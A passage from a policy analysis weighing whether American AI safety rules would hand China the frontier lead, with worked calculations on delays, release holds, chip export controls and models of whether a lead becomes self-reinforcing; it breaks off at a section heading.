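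Bessent told Breitbart in September that America couldn't pause. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks were to advance around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI there, the Free Press Journal reports, and the status of both the dialogue and the channel is unclear.

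Neither government has proposed limits on training through these talks, so the talks give no reason to expect China to match an American delay. The incident channel could still help both sides avoid misreading an accident as an attack, if each answers when the other calls. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the spy balloon affair of 2023.

### Whether Beijing is racing for the frontier

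The argument that regulating AI at home would hand China a permanent lead assumes that both countries have the same goal. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, which is the purpose of the "AI Plus" initiative. They aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. They care about running models cheaply and about robots, where China's manufacturing supply chains help. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

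Chan gives two causes, Beijing's preferences and its constraints. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's shortage of chips and capital gives it good reason to concentrate on cheap models and wide use, and its leaders might choose differently if the shortage ended. Alibaba and DeepSeek do talk about general intelligence. Thorbecke also cites Qian's view that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many Westerners realise, because its researchers use other terms for it. Beijing's present policy is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese companies would do with a lead.

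Other American analysts think developing the most advanced AI is only part of the contest. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguish five races, including the races to use AI in the economy and to supply other countries with chips, data centres and standards. They consider America's position less secure in these than in developing the most advanced AI.

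The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives this view a historical basis in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which improve over a long period and have uses in almost every industry. Ding argues that power goes to the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy, not to the one that dominates the newest industry, as many scholars had assumed. Spreading it takes decades and depends on having many ordinary engineers who can apply it. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy by spreading machine tools across its factories. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, which adopted computers more widely.

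If Ding is right, a few months' lead at the frontier matters much less than Trump or Amodei believes, and a rule that delays frontier models by days hardly matters. But Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, and none of the technologies in them could do research on its own successors. If AI came to improve itself quickly, a country might gain a decisive advantage before the technology could spread through an economy.

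His theory doesn't automatically favour China either. In work published in 2023, he found that China was much weaker at spreading technologies through its economy than at inventing them. Qian makes the related point that Americans often mistake Beijing's plans for achievements. The State Council has set a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

### Who uses AI more

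The available figures on adoption measure different things. By the end of 2025 more than 30 per cent of Chinese manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) had deployed AI, according to official data in 24 Chasa's *Китай публикува насоки за насърчаване на заетостта*. At about the same time, roughly 18 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. The comparison doesn't show that China is ahead, because the Chinese figure leaves out small companies, which adopt new technology less often, while the American one includes them.

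Americans seem more likely than Chinese people to use AI. In August 2025 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users that June, or 36.5 per cent of the population. The Chinese percentage would be higher without children and pensioners, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Microsoft's estimates for late 2025 also put the United States ahead, with about 28 per cent of working-age people using AI against 16 per cent in China, though Microsoft has less data from Chinese platforms.

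China is far ahead in factories. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these robots do fixed tasks and use little modern AI, but the companies that install them have the engineers and data to add it. Taken together, the figures suggest that the United States leads in office work and China leads in manufacturing, but they don't show who will be ahead in 20 years, which is Ding's question.

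### Rules on users

On the adoption view, rules for hospitals, banks and employers deserve more attention than rules for OpenAI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the usual American example. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. Organisations using it would have had to assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal. Lawmakers replaced the Act with a lighter version before these duties took effect.

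Suppose, for illustration, that full use of AI would eventually raise a country's output by 10 per cent, and that adoption spreads evenly over 20 years. If such a rule delayed adoption by a year, output would be half a per cent lower than otherwise for most of that time. If it instead slowed adoption by a tenth, the shortfall would grow to 1 per cent of output by year 20 and disappear about two years later, when adoption was complete. For an economy the size of America's, half a per cent is more than $100 billion a year, far more than any frontier law costs.

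Rules like Colorado's may not slow adoption that much. When Kathryn Bonney and colleagues at the Census Bureau asked American firms in 2023 and 2024 why they didn't plan to use AI, the most common answer was that it didn't suit their business. This evidence is dated, since models have improved greatly, but it suggests that regulation was not the main obstacle. Rules can also encourage adoption, because a hospital may be more willing to buy a system that somebody has checked. The GDPR studies suggest the opposite for small companies.

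China restrains adoption too. Besides the rules on public services and the court's liability rules, the State Council has issued guidelines to limit job losses from AI, 24 Chasa reports. Beijing wants AI in every industry but also fears unemployment.

### Whether lost ground can be won back

A country that adopts AI late can usually catch up by buying what others have developed, often more cheaply, though it does not recover the output it lost by waiting. Lost foreign markets are harder to win back because of *switching costs*, the expense of moving from one supplier to another. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI and could save 20 per cent with another supplier would recover a switching cost of $100,000 in six months. If the switch cost $2 million, recovering it would take ten years, and the company would probably stay where it is.

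Developers can switch easily when only the model has to change. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Alibaba's Qwen has overtaken Meta's Llama, once the standard open model. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Llama's fall shows how quickly developers leave one open model for a better one, though some Americans see a lasting loss in these figures. An American company that released a strong open model could win many developers back. Meta and others haven't kept pace mainly because giving models away earns little, not because of any safety law.

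Chips, data centres and government systems tie customers down for longer. Ron Wright, co-founder of an industry association, argues in the Washington Examiner article *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) that rival ecosystems are difficult to displace once developers build tools around them and governments base their purchases on them. He wants American companies to sell more chips abroad, including older ones to China. Similarly, David Sacks has said that America wins if 80 per cent of the world uses the American "tech stack", meaning its chips, cloud services and models together.

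China's own chip market is the best evidence for Wright's claim. Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of it before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41 per cent. Chinese laboratories now adapt their software to Huawei's hardware, and Beijing wants self-sufficiency, so Nvidia may never regain its old share even if Washington lifts every restriction. But American export controls and Chinese industrial policy caused that loss, not safety rules for developers.

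Selling more chips to China would also shorten America's frontier lead. Under the formula from the section on measuring the lead, halving America's compute advantage shortens the lead by about three months at thirteenfold growth. Advocates of selling the American stack have to show that the market share is worth those months. The trade-off is much weaker in Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, where American companies could sell cloud services without supplying Chinese laboratories. Kahl and Mitre say American companies neglect poorer countries because richer ones pay more, while China offers subsidised systems that are "good enough". Cheaper financing would help American companies in those markets more than lighter regulation at home.

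Beijing may itself limit how far Chinese AI spreads. In 2026 it proposed controls on exporting 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models trained on sensitive data that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Running such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that other open-source exports would get easier licensing. Foreign customers who rely on the largest closed Chinese models would need Beijing's permission to keep receiving them, so some would have reason to keep an American supplier as well.

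## Could a rule use up the lead? Worked cases

A rule can put Chinese models in front only if it delays American developers by longer than their lead. The observed lead is about seven months, but a delay of that length would not necessarily erase it, because Chinese developers copy American models and would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

### Subtracting the delay

IFP estimates from compute that the unaided lead, U, is 13 months. This is the bottom of the plausible range, so using it favours people who worry about China. IFP also estimates that copying recovers about half of that lead, which leaves an observed lead of 6.5 months. If a rule delays American developers by D months while Chinese companies keep adding compute at their old rate, the unaided lead falls to U − D. A four-month delay would therefore cut it from 13 months to nine.

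The effect on the observed lead depends on how much Chinese companies can still gain by copying. If copying still recovers half of the gap, then

observed lead = (U − D) / 2

and a four-month delay leaves 4.5 months. If copying still recovers 6.5 months, then

observed lead = U − D − 6.5

and the same delay leaves 2.5 months. Four months of delay therefore costs between two and four months of observed lead.

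A follower probably gains less when the lead is smaller, which supports the first version. The second version treats distillation as a fourfold increase in compute, which is worth 6.5 months under the compute formula, whatever the size of the gap. Someone defending a rule should use the second version, because it is less favourable to their case.

Copying also has a limit, because a company that trains on a stronger model's answers can approach that model but can't pass it by imitation alone. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader but loses that shelter on pulling out to pass. On this reasoning, a delay of seven or eight months might let Chinese companies catch up, but they would need their own compute and methods to move ahead. Moving ahead requires a delay longer than U (13 months).

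### Where the assumptions are weak

These figures are calculated from stated assumptions and are not forecasts, and the limit on copying is less strict than the cyclist comparison implies. A company can distil a rival's model and then keep training the result by trial and reward. In coding, automatic tests can confirm a correct answer even if the original model could never have produced it. If a Chinese company kept all 6.5 months it had gained by copying and then progressed at its usual speed, it would overtake after 6.5 months of American delay. The true threshold lies between 6.5 and 13 months, but nobody has measured where.

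The 13-month figure also assumes that Chinese companies, left to themselves, would do no better than their compute implies. If they are more inventive than that, some of what looks like copying is their own work and U is smaller, which matters little for short delays but a great deal for long ones. Suppose U is eight months. A four-month delay would then leave an observed lead of 2.5 to 3.3 months, close to the earlier range of 2.5 to 4.5. But a one-year delay would put Chinese companies four months ahead, whereas with U at 13 months they would still be a month behind.

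China's compute might also grow faster than America's. If the American advantage fell from sixteenfold to eightfold during a delay, the lead would shrink by another 3.2 months. Chinese factories are unlikely to cause that soon. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that electricity can't replace missing chips and memory. Any sudden growth in Chinese compute would therefore have to come from American chips. That is much less certain over a longer period, and Astral Codex Ten expects China to solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s.

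U may also be larger than 13 months, and every case below would then look better for the United States.

### Five cases

The table applies both versions of the calculation to five kinds of rule. All figures are in months unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Delay to American research | Unaided lead afterwards | Observed lead if copying recovers half | Observed lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
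| No rule | 0 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Reporting duties | 5 days | 12.8 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Six-month release hold | 0 | 13 | 9.5 in-house, 3.5 public | 6.5 in-house, 0.5 public |
| Half the training compute withdrawn | 3.2 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Growth 10 per cent slower for five years | 6 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| One-year national pause | 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Reporting duties would use up five days of the American lead if they took 2 per cent of a developer's compute. Evaluators' estimates of the lead differ by months, so no one could detect a change this small. Ten such laws together would use up about a month and a half.

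Withdrawing half the training compute would reduce a sixteenfold advantage to an eightfold one, which shortens the lead by a quarter. The fraction is the same at any rate of compute growth, because faster growth shrinks the delay and the original lead in the same proportion (ln(2) / ln(16) = 1/4). This makes the compute case one of the sturdier results in the table, although it assumes that training methods keep improving as before. If the cut also reached the compute that researchers use for experiments, American methods would improve more slowly, and eventually so would the Chinese methods that borrow from them.

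The effect also depends on which compute the law covers. Qian cites estimates by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power. Pre-training, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, falls from 67 per cent of their combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent in late 2026. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5 per cent to a projected 55 per cent. At the late 2026 shares, a law that halved only pre-training would cut their total compute by less than 4 per cent, while one that halved only post-training would cut it by more than a quarter.

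Slower growth does the most damage, and its cause is the hardest to see. If growth slows by 10 per cent, the delay reaches the full 13 months after nearly 11 years. Chinese chip production might also have improved by then. If the compute advantage had halved in the first five years, the unaided lead would be under four months. Indexes such as Epoch AI's would show the lead shrinking, so lawmakers would get some warning, but they would struggle to tell whether regulation was to blame.

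A one-year pause is the only case in the table that makes overtaking a serious possibility. It leaves an unaided lead of one month, far less than the uncertainty in U. In the less favourable version, Chinese companies catch up after six and a half months. If they could build on what they had copied, they might be up to five and a half months ahead when the pause ends.

This applies to a pause by every leading American company. The fastest company sets the pace of the frontier, so a company that stops alone mostly gives up its own position. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, one company's year-long pause would shorten the country's lead by a few months at most. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying training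 its next model.

Unlike a pause, a permanent ban would outlast any lead. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If American companies stopped just short of the forbidden level, Chinese companies would reach the same point within about 13 months under these assumptions. After that, only Chinese restraint or an agreement could keep them from going further. The sponsors could reply that a system nobody can control wouldn't benefit whoever builds it. That reply concerns premise 6, the weighing of harms, and doesn't dispute that China could build one.

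### Holding finished models back

Unlike the other cases in the table, the release hold separates America's lead in research from its lead in public models, two leads that are normally close. American research continues during a six-month hold, but Chinese companies can copy only public models, which are six months old.

With U at 13, Chinese companies working alone would be 13 months behind the best hidden model inside an American laboratory and seven months behind the best public one. If copying recovers half of the gap to the public model, they gain 3.5 months, which leaves them 3.5 months behind the public model and 9.5 behind the hidden one. If copying still recovers 6.5 months, they trail the public model by half a month and the hidden one by 6.5, as before. The hold therefore either preserves the real lead or widens it by about three months.

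ChinaTalk similarly concludes that release delays would probably sustain the true gap and might widen it. It assumes that copying gains China about six months. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. This slightly overstates the benefit to the United States, because the older models would still be worth copying.

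Claude Mythos Preview is a rough comparison, because Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026 and never put it on general sale. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* reports a forecast by the think tank IAPS that China will have a model of that level by February 2027, ten months later. A co-founder of Z.ai expects one before the end of 2026. A lag of eight to ten months would be longer than the recent average, as the calculation predicts. But both dates are guesses, one by an interested party, and Chinese companies could copy other strong American models in the meantime.

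A hold also does nothing to prevent theft, and a thief who stole the weights of a hidden model would immediately erase the real lead. The longer a company keeps its best model in-house, the more that model is worth stealing. A law that requires holds but not better security could therefore shorten the lead it was not meant to affect.

The assumption that research continues at full speed may also be wrong. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that the wait for regulators in 2023 "genuinely slowed things down" for Chinese companies. Those companies were young and didn't know what the rules would say, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic could probably plan around a hold of known length. ChinaTalk expects such delays to hurt American companies but doubts that the lost sales would necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

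The political effect might be larger than the technical one. In the table, the public gap shrinks from 6.5 months to 3.5 or to almost nothing. Most published measures of the American lead are based on public models, so the press would report that China had caught up even though the best American models were unreleased. Foreign customers choosing between public models would have reason to consider Chinese ones.

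Regulators could soften this by allowing limited access during the hold. Anthropic says the developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. A hold without such access would leave those bugs unfixed for longer, and attackers might find them with a Chinese model a few months later.

ChinaTalk's other scenario limits what companies put into their research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate it. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, and that a government could combine them with release delays. The combination does surprisingly well in the arithmetic. With half the training compute withdrawn, U falls to 9.8 months. A six-month hold then leaves Chinese companies only 3.8 months behind the best public model before any copying. If copying recovers half of that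 gap, they trail the hidden frontier by about eight months, and if it recovers all of it they trail by six, compared with 6.5 today. Even with half the training compute, American companies would be about as far ahead inside their laboratories as they are today, though not necessarily in the products they sell.

ChinaTalk infers from such reasoning that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. The cases support this for delays of a few months, but not for a year. A long series of limits on inputs would also bring back the problem of slower growth.

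### Plans that spend the lead

According to ChinaTalk, the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought have each set out how the United States might pace AI development, but nobody had combined such plans with the estimates of how much China copies. Amodei's plan, the most prominent, allows a slowdown only within the American lead.

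In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety research. Without an agreement with China, that much time would be hard to get. An extra year would use up nearly all of a 13-month unaided lead, and two years would exceed even the high estimate of 21 months.

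Anthropic proposes lengthening the lead to 12 to 24 months through tighter chip controls and an end to distillation. In its favourable scenario for 2028, an ability that appears in American models that year doesn't reach Chinese ones until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic thinks a long lead would make companies more careful, because in a close race companies feel pressure to skip precautions and governments hesitate to impose them. This is a reasonable case for wanting a lead, but a lead allows a slowdown only if somebody is willing to let it shrink.

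If Chinese companies could copy nothing through distillation, the observed lead would equal the unaided one, and a four-month delay would leave nine months instead of 4.5 or 2.5. The United States would be further ahead after any given delay. But by stopping distillation, Amodei's plan would also remove ChinaTalk's reason for optimism, because Chinese progress would no longer slow when American progress did. Each month of delay would then shorten the lead by a full month.

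*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Its outline for legislation includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with access like an employee's), a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule tying the growth of capabilities to progress on safeguards. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill.

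The speed limit is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on future models. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The company could use its older models in the meantime, so it would not lose the whole period. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days costs

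days lost per model = w × (1 − 1/s)

| Waiting period | New model makes research 20 per cent faster | New model makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

These losses add up from one model to the next. If a company trained three such models a year under a 90-day wait, and each made research 20 per cent faster, it would lose 45 days a year, slightly more than under the 10 per cent slowdown in the five cases. If each model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose about four and a half months a year and use up an unaided lead of 13 months in about three years.

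The rule slows development only a little while AI adds little to research, and much more as self-improvement takes hold. Amodei intends this, since he wants people to have time to study each model before it helps build the next. But the speed limit would also threaten the lead most when falling behind might matter most. A Chinese company with models equally good at research would not have to wait unless Beijing required it to.

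Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself and will keep new frontier models out of such research for 14 days, except for safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as noting that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants in law. Anthropic's competitors haven't agreed to wait, so a company that waited 90 days on its own might fall behind them.

Anthropic also moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and protect its weights better, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company had done the same, the observed lead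 would have fallen from 6.5 months to between five and six. Since only Anthropic did, the national lead probably hardly moved.

The outline's last rule could cause a much longer delay. InfoCom reports that it would let the government block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards. Nobody can say how long a block would last. There might be no delay if companies prepared well, or the block might outlast the lead. Such a law would need a way to review a block as the lead shrank, and the officials reviewing it would need a better estimate of the lead than anyone now has.

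If China slowed down too, the size of the lead would matter much less, because a delay that both countries share equally cancels out in the formula. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare to coordinate internationally on pacing automated AI research. IFP recommends using the bilateral AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities, and preparing ways to verify that each side follows them.

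### How large a lead is enough

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, objects that people who want a bigger lead before regulating AI won't say how big it should be. On a trip to Washington, several people told Qian that the United States should tighten export controls and block distillation so that it would feel more comfortable about pacing. None had a clear answer when asked how far ahead was far enough. Qian concludes from the policies on offer that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Without a number, people can use "get ahead first" as a reason against regulation indefinitely.

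Let m be the smallest observed lead, in months, that the United States is willing to accept. The longest delay that preserves this lead is U − 2m if copying recovers half of the gap, and 6.5 − m if copying recovers 6.5 months.

| Smallest acceptable observed lead | Longest affordable delay, less favourable version | Longest affordable delay, more favourable version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6.5 months | 13 months |
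| 2 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| 6.5 months | 0 | 0 |

Someone content with a three-month lead could accept any of the state laws and a halving of training compute. Someone who insists on keeping today's lead could not accept any delay. Someone who wants the largest possible lead could never accept a delay, even if the lead grew to two years, because America would always have a larger lead if it moved faster. Qian is right that more export controls can't satisfy someone who holds this last position.

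One reasonable reply is that a lead has no natural threshold, since each month of it may bring some benefit. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and "really, every month counts". Someone who holds this view can still accept a rule if what it prevents is worth more than the lead it uses up. But they have to count a five-day delay as a loss of about five days and weigh it against the rule's benefit, instead of treating any loss as disqualifying.

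Qian's explanation is mainly that anxiety about losing makes Americans overreact to selected evidence. That may be true of some officials, but others have a better reason to avoid naming a number. Estimates of the lead run from four to ten months, and the value of a month depends on what the best models can do at the time. A cautious official might reasonably ask for a margin on top of m. If the margin is three months and m is three, the less favourable version allows a delay of about two weeks, which is enough for reporting duties and almost nothing else.

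### Chips move the lead further

Chips are a much bigger concern than a few days of delay. Astral Codex Ten cites IFP's projections of how much new compute each country would add in 2026 under different export policies. The last column below converts each ratio into months using the formula for thirteenfold growth, as if the ratio applied to all compute and lasted.

| Scenario for 2026 | American additions divided by Chinese additions | Unaided lead implied |
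|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 | 16 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10 | 11 months |
| Advanced chips sold to China | 1.7 | 2.5 months |

On these figures, smuggling shortens the lead by about five months, and open sales on top of that would shorten it by more than eight. A reporting law shortens it by five days, so selling the chips would reduce the lead roughly 50 times as much as the law. The projections are from 2025 and cover whole countries and newly added chips, so none of them matches the sixteenfold advantage of the top American laboratories. The extreme case has not happened. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, in January 2026, but Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers.

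Exporting a chip to China both adds to Chinese compute and reduces American compute if an American company would otherwise have bought it. One probably would have, since Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next. Suppose American companies have 16 units of compute and Chinese companies have one. Sending one American unit to China lowers the ratio from 16 to 7.5, which shortens the unaided lead by about three and a half months, slightly more than withdrawing half of all American training compute would.

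Besides citing market share, supporters of chip sales argue that shortages force Chinese developers to become more efficient. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that if a compute shortage made companies stronger, very strict safety rules would strengthen American companies too, which opponents of such rules don't believe. The same standard of consistency applies to Alexander. Anyone who defends a rule because it uses little compute can't dismiss a chip sale to China as small without working out its size.

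The inconsistency Alexander describes applies only to people who oppose safety rules and favour chip sales. A politician who wants tight export controls and no new rules can accept all of these figures and still say that every month counts. For that politician, the comparison shows only that tighter controls could make up for the time lost to a rule. A bill that delays developers and leaves the controls alone would shorten the lead without that offset.

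The US has room to tighten its chip export controls. 80,000 Hours reports that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits, and they rent the best chips abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

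Enforcement has worked in some places. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Renting chips is harder to police because they never cross a border. The House passed a bill to control rentals by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but Anthropic noted in May that the Senate had not. The Commerce Department has since tightened its own rules.

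If China lost all the American chips that supply two-thirds of its compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would triple and the unaided lead would grow by about five months. Washington can't recover chips already installed in China, so the achievable gain is smaller. Even half of the five months would offset most of the delay from withdrawing half of America's training compute.

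## What would make a lost lead permanent

If a rule did use up the American lead and Chinese developers moved ahead, Congress could repeal the rule, and American companies could then copy Chinese models as Chinese companies now copy theirs. According to Premise 5 of the permanence claim, this would not be enough to win the lead back. Most arguments for the premise rely on the idea that a lead would help a country pull further ahead faster than its rivals could catch up.

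### Feedback against diffusion

One equation expresses the basic idea. Let G be the gap in capability between the leader and the follower. Let f be the rate at which the lead feeds on itself, for example because better models do more of the research on the next ones, and let c be the rate at which the follower catches up through diffusion. Then

rate of change of G = (f − c) × G

The table assumes that the follower closes 10 per cent of the gap each month (c = 0.10). All the numbers are illustrative.

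| Feedback f, per month | What happens to the gap | Size after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Halves about every 12 months | A quarter of the original |
| 0.10 | Stays the same | Unchanged |
| 0.15 | Doubles about every 14 months | Just over three times the original |

Whether the gap grows depends only on f and c, not on its initial size. If f were 0.15, even a tiny Chinese lead would keep growing after the rule that caused it was repealed. A large lead would fade after repeal if f were 0.04. With f at 0.15, starting with a gap one-seventh the size would only delay its reaching any given level by about three years.

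In the strongest version of the permanence claim, c is zero. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects AI systems to take over AI research entirely. On this view, a country's pace of progress would then depend only on how good its best systems were, so any gap "could only grow over time", and a small lead would become insurmountable. Abiri's evidence that AI leads erode quickly concerns c, and it comes from years when people still did most of the research, so we can't use it to estimate how large f might become.

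The equation also leaves out the research that a follower does for itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds it:

rate of change of G = v − a − δG

Here v is the leader's speed, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. Gan starts from an AI Futures Project scenario in which the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. Catching up takes twice as long as the gap because copying supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress at first, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Fitting the model to this scenario gives a δ of 0.106, close to the 0.10 in the table.

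Gan also works through a case in which the follower takes the lead and then loses it. The leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly carries on, and the follower passes it after 12 months. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so once the leader restarts, it needs only 3.6 months for work that would have taken 18 at the beginning. The follower has nobody to copy while it is ahead, and its own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's pace, so the leader passes it again about two months after restarting. The leader reaches the end of the scale, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower can copy again once it is behind, and by Gan's equations it reaches the end of the scale at about month 45. The feedback in this model is strong, making research ten times as productive along the way, but the country with more compute still finishes first.

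The result depends on how much more compute the leader has. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower working at 13 per cent of the leader's pace has 58 times less compute. With the sixteenfold ratio that IFP estimates for American and Chinese companies, the follower would work at a quarter of the leader's pace and finish at about month 38, slightly ahead of the leader. The longest pause the leader could recover from would then be about 34 months instead of 46. Both are far longer than any delay in the worked cases.

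### The RAND model

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, from the research organisation RAND, examines the same contest across whole economies. He imagines a leading and a following bloc once AI can do any work that people do. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state in which feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until, barring a large outside shock, no policy available to the follower can restore the balance.

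Sytsma tracks four gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, x, measures how good their AI and other technology is, and the deployment gap, z, how widely they use AI in production. The hardware gap, h, covers the chips, data centres and energy needed to run it, and the capital gap, κ, covers everything else, such as factories and machines. He measures all of them in natural logarithms, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Capital receives 30 per cent of income, which makes the income gap

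y = 0.3κ + 0.7(x + z)

The leader begins with a head start in technology, deployment and hardware that lasts between three and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = λx·x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z − τ × (z − h, if z is larger)

change in h = μ·y + λh·h

Each λ is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink on its own. A negative value means that rivals catch up, and at −0.14 a year a gap halves in about five years. A positive λx represents recursive self-improvement, in which better AI helps to build still better AI. The other terms describe how one gap affects another. Makers learn how to improve AI when it is widely used (β), and better AI gets used more widely (ρ). Income pays for more hardware (μ), and a shortage of hardware holds deployment back (τ).

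The head start in Sytsma's simulations resembles the one a temporary American rule would give China, though he doesn't model regulation. It ends on its own, as China's would when the rule was repealed, and the simulations then track whether its effects last.

### When a gap closes and when it runs away

The outcome depends partly on whether hardware is scarce and on how quickly investors respond to higher productivity. Sytsma combines these into four cases.

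| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | Case 1: the gap runs away if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | Case 2: the gap runs away if income buys hardware fast enough |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Case 3: as case 1, but the income gap opens later | Case 4: as case 2, with slower effects that can also build on each other |

In cases 1 and 3 the gaps close only if two conditions hold:

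λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The first condition requires catching up to be stronger than self-reinforcement across technology and deployment combined. The second requires it to also be stronger than the loop in which use improves AI and better AI spreads further. If λx is positive, the second condition always fails, because Sytsma assumes that λz is negative. But the gaps can keep widening even when λx is negative, if β and ρ are large enough. Slow capital markets delay the effect on income but don't change whether the gaps keep widening.

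In case 2, scarce hardware replaces deployment in the loop, and the gaps close only if

λz < τ, λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx(λh + μ) > β·μ

In words, the bottleneck must limit deployment, the technology and hardware gaps must shrink on balance, and catch-up must be stronger than the loop in which income buys hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves AI. Case 4 has more conditions because capital responds late, but it includes the last of these unchanged.

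Two of Sytsma's examples show how much hardware matters. In one, every λ is −0.2, so rivals catch up fairly fast, but β and ρ are both 0.9. With enough hardware, the gap would double about once a year. With scarce hardware and μ at 0.1, the gap would still keep growing but would take about four and a half years to double.

The other example has λs of −0.15, with β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. The gap keeps growing if hardware is plentiful. If hardware is scarce, the gap closes, but so slowly that halving it takes about 32 years. A lead like that would eventually disappear, but the country that lost it would be little better off than if the lead were permanent.

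### What the simulations found

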